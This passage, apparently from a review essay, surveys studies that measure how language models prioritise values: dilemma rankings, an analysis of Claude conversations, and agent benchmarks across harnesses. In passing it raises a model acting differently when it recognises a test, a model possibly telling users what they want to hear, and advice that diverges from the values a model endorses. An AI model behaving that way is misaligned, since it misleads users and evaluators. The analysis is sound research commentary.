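For short answers, the models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosing counts in favour of honesty and courage, among other values, and staying silent counts in favour of privacy and independence. The researchers scored the values with a rating system from online team games, dividing the credit for each choice among the values on the chosen side. For long answers, they asked the models for five, ten or 20 arguments, starting with those for the most preferred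 values, and scored each value by how early it appeared.

Rankings from the short and long answers correlated only weakly. The two rankings measure different things, so this alone doesn't prove that the models' priorities changed. A model might choose to disclose for the sake of honesty but open its essay with an argument about courage because it is easier to explain. Comparing essays of different lengths is easier to interpret, since only the number of arguments changes. Those correlations were also weak, although the rankings from 10 and 20 arguments correlated more strongly with each other than with the ranking from 5. Assistant training modestly improved consistency on the dilemmas but did not reliably improve it on a second set of questions about public issues such as crime and automation.

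Chance also limits how well any two rankings can agree. There were 301 values to rank, and many must have come up rarely. Nair and Wang therefore generated ten essays per question at a single length and compared the resulting rankings. OLMo 7B's rankings were inconsistent even at the same length, so the simplest conclusion is that the method found no ordering for that model. The other models' rankings were more repeatable, so length may have a real effect on them. A conditional ordering is unlikely to explain such an effect, because nobody would defend putting honesty above privacy when giving five arguments and below it when giving ten.

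### What a model mentions in ordinary use

In all these studies, researchers set the questions. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked instead at what people were already asking the company's assistant, Claude.

Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. They used a model to remove those that mostly concerned facts, which left 308,210. They then prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name the values that the assistant's replies showed, whether stated or implied by how it helped, redirected or framed a choice. For example, if a user complained about a mismatched job and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 different values, which the researchers grouped into five families: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Human reviewers accepted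 the labels in 98.8 per cent of the cases they checked. However, the assistant being judged was also Claude, and the researchers acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness.

Five values made up almost a quarter of all the labels.

| Value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

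Transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness were also the steadiest across tasks. But even transparency, the steadiest of all, was common in some kinds of work and rare in others, and the standard deviation of its frequency across tasks was 1.23 times its average. Most values were much more specialised. "Healthy boundaries" came up when people asked for advice about relationships, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. Three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than one conversation in 2,500.

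A model that expresses helpfulness most often doesn't necessarily rank it highest. If a model expresses helpfulness 23 times in 100 conversations and harm prevention only twice, but the two values conflict only in those two conversations and the model refuses to help both times, it has put harm prevention first every time they conflicted. A value can also be common just because acting on it rarely requires giving up another. This is true of clarity, so a model's frequent clarity is weak evidence that it gives clarity high priority.

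For the same reason, the specialised values don't prove that Claude's priorities change with the task. Boundaries are relevant to a question about relationships but not to one about a war. We would expect this if Claude's values had the same ordering everywhere and circumstances determined which of them were relevant, as Schwartz says of people.

Some of the variation also came from users. When Claude supported what a user valued, it expressed the same value in about a fifth of cases. Claude could be applying a steady priority of helping people with what they care about, or telling them what they want to hear. Huang and colleagues do not say which.

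The 3 per cent of conversations in which Claude strongly resisted the user are more informative, because resisting meant not doing what the user asked. Users in these conversations tended to express values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", and Claude responded with ethical boundaries and harm prevention. Claude also stated its ethical values more explicitly when it resisted, much as Schwartz expects people to become aware of their values in a conflict.

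Even these conversations are weak evidence of how much Claude values helping relative to avoiding harm. Many involved requests that probably broke Anthropic's rules, such as requests for hacking techniques. Refusing them is like the official refusing to send a file that would expose a patient and protect nobody. Claude may also have been following a learned rule for such requests without weighing anything. Borderline requests, where a slightly better purpose would have changed the answer, would be better evidence.

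### Endorsing a value and acting on it

ConflictScope, a method that Andy Liu and colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model to write situations in which two values from a researcher's list conflict. The tested models respond to each situation in two ways, by choosing between described actions and by replying freely to a simulated user. Another model judges which value each free reply served. In free replies, the models gave less priority to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy, than when choosing between actions.

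*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, which found a shift between an abstract questionnaire and concrete conflicts, based its conflicts on 12 pairs of values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. This ties the conflicts to a theory of people's motives, whereas Liu and colleagues' method can test whatever values a developer cares about.

The shift that Liu and colleagues found has two plausible explanations. A person's request for help may be a reason to respect that person's wishes, in which case the models have a defensible conditional ordering. Or a list of options may simply make the possible harm more noticeable. In Dietrich and List's terms, the format would then change which properties motivate the model. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the simulated user mention the harm. If the models then went back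 to protecting people, they had probably missed the harm in their free replies.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) compared what models endorse with the advice they give. They collected 4,941 dilemmas in which someone seeks guidance, and removed explicit mentions of values. For each dilemma, the model first indicated whether an adviser should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of Schwartz's ten values. It also wrote advice twice, once immediately and once after four steps of written reasoning. A judging model then labelled the values in the advice.

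The agreement score below is an average over the three labels (encourage, discourage and neutral) and would be 1 if the advice always matched the endorsements. The figures come from the same 500 dilemmas.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
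| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Three of the four models matched their endorsements less well after reasoning. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning that a model appears to reason from principles but its advice doesn't follow them.

The measurements don't fully support that description. When the researchers compared endorsements with advice, they treated any value the advice didn't mention as neutral. Suppose the official says that both privacy and tradition deserve encouragement, then advises a colleague to keep a file closed without mentioning tradition. She would lose marks for tradition even though she did nothing against it. The same will often happen to a model that endorses six values and writes one paragraph. Some mismatches must also come from the judging model, whose labels agreed substantially but far from perfectly with those of human annotators.

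The first task doesn't require the model to rank its values either, so when two values it endorsed conflict, advice that seems to contradict one of them may be the first evidence of how the model ranks them. Testing for a real reversal would require asking the model which of the two values should come first in that dilemma and comparing its answer with its advice.

Their analysis of GPT-4o's reasoning is better evidence. Power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice that followed, while security and universalism were more likely to remain. One would not expect this pattern from a model with no ordering of values. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to recognise many considerations but to voice the socially acceptable ones. The pattern could therefore reflect either a priority among values or a habit of tactful writing.

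### When the model can use tools

Besides giving advice, an AI agent can search a database, change an entry or send a message, so its priorities have consequences even when no one asks about them. For *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 394 small simulated workplaces for such agents, with 4,335 tasks that each set two values against each other. The task description doesn't mention the conflict, which emerges as the agent does the work.

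For each task, the researchers prepared two reference solutions, one favouring each of the two values being compared, and listed the observable steps that distinguish them. A judging model used these steps to score what the agent noticed, how it interpreted the evidence and what it did. Psychologists checked the tasks and often repaired them. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry model to rank the values, which came from 28 lists in psychology.

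Fourteen models ran in the same simple *harness*, the software that passes a model's instructions to its tools and returns the results. Their rankings had much in common. On one list of 14 everyday values, family loyalty came first or second for ten models, and privacy was among the last three for all of them. On a list of personality traits, conscientiousness usually came near the top.

This agreement may reflect the tasks as much as the models. An agent given a task will tend to favour whatever helps complete it, and conscientiousness helps more often than privacy does. If protecting privacy usually meant leaving the work incomplete, privacy would rank low even for an agent that cared about it a lot. The formula ignores how much was at stake, as it did with the official's files. Raising the sensitivity of the data while keeping the task the same would show whether the agents put privacy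 ahead of the task once the data were sensitive enough.

Dong and colleagues also tested four models on matching items, presented both as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks. A model's priorities often differed clearly between the two forms. They then tested three models in three more elaborate harnesses: Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. When OpenClaw replaced the simple harness, conformity rose from seventh to second among ten values for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.08 to 8.48 on a ten-point scale in Codex.

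The same harness could move different models' scores in opposite directions. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 and raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. So a simple rule such as "Codex makes agents more open-minded" can't predict how a new model will behave in it. Some of the differences could be due to chance, and repeated runs in the same harness would show how much. The largest differences look too big to be chance, but they don't count as a conditional ordering until someone can say which feature of the harness matters and why it should.

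These results count against the agent having stable priorities if the agent is the trained model. But if the agent is the model together with its harness, the software that runs it, then the results compare different agents, and each may be consistent. The hospital should prefer the second description because it will install a particular combination of model and harness, which means it can't rely on tests of the same model in other software.

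Another weakness of all these tests is that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Applying an ordering measured only in tests to ordinary use therefore means assuming that such recognition made no difference.

Finally, Dong and colleagues tried to change the agents' priorities. They gave each agent a new order for five moral values, as different as possible from its usual one, either in the prompt or as a *skill*, a set of written instructions built into the harness. With the prompt, the agents put an average of 1.3 of the five values in exactly the right place, hardly better than the average of 1 expected from a random order. With the skill, they put an average of 3.7 in the right place, although this figure uses the best harness for each model. GPT-5.4 in Codex reproduced the whole order.

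An agent that follows a written order of priorities this closely does have an ordering, at least while the instructions are in place. But it may only be doing as it is told, like the officials who shared records under a government notice. To find out whether the agent has any priorities beyond following instructions, an experimenter could remove the skill or give it an order it has some reason to reject.
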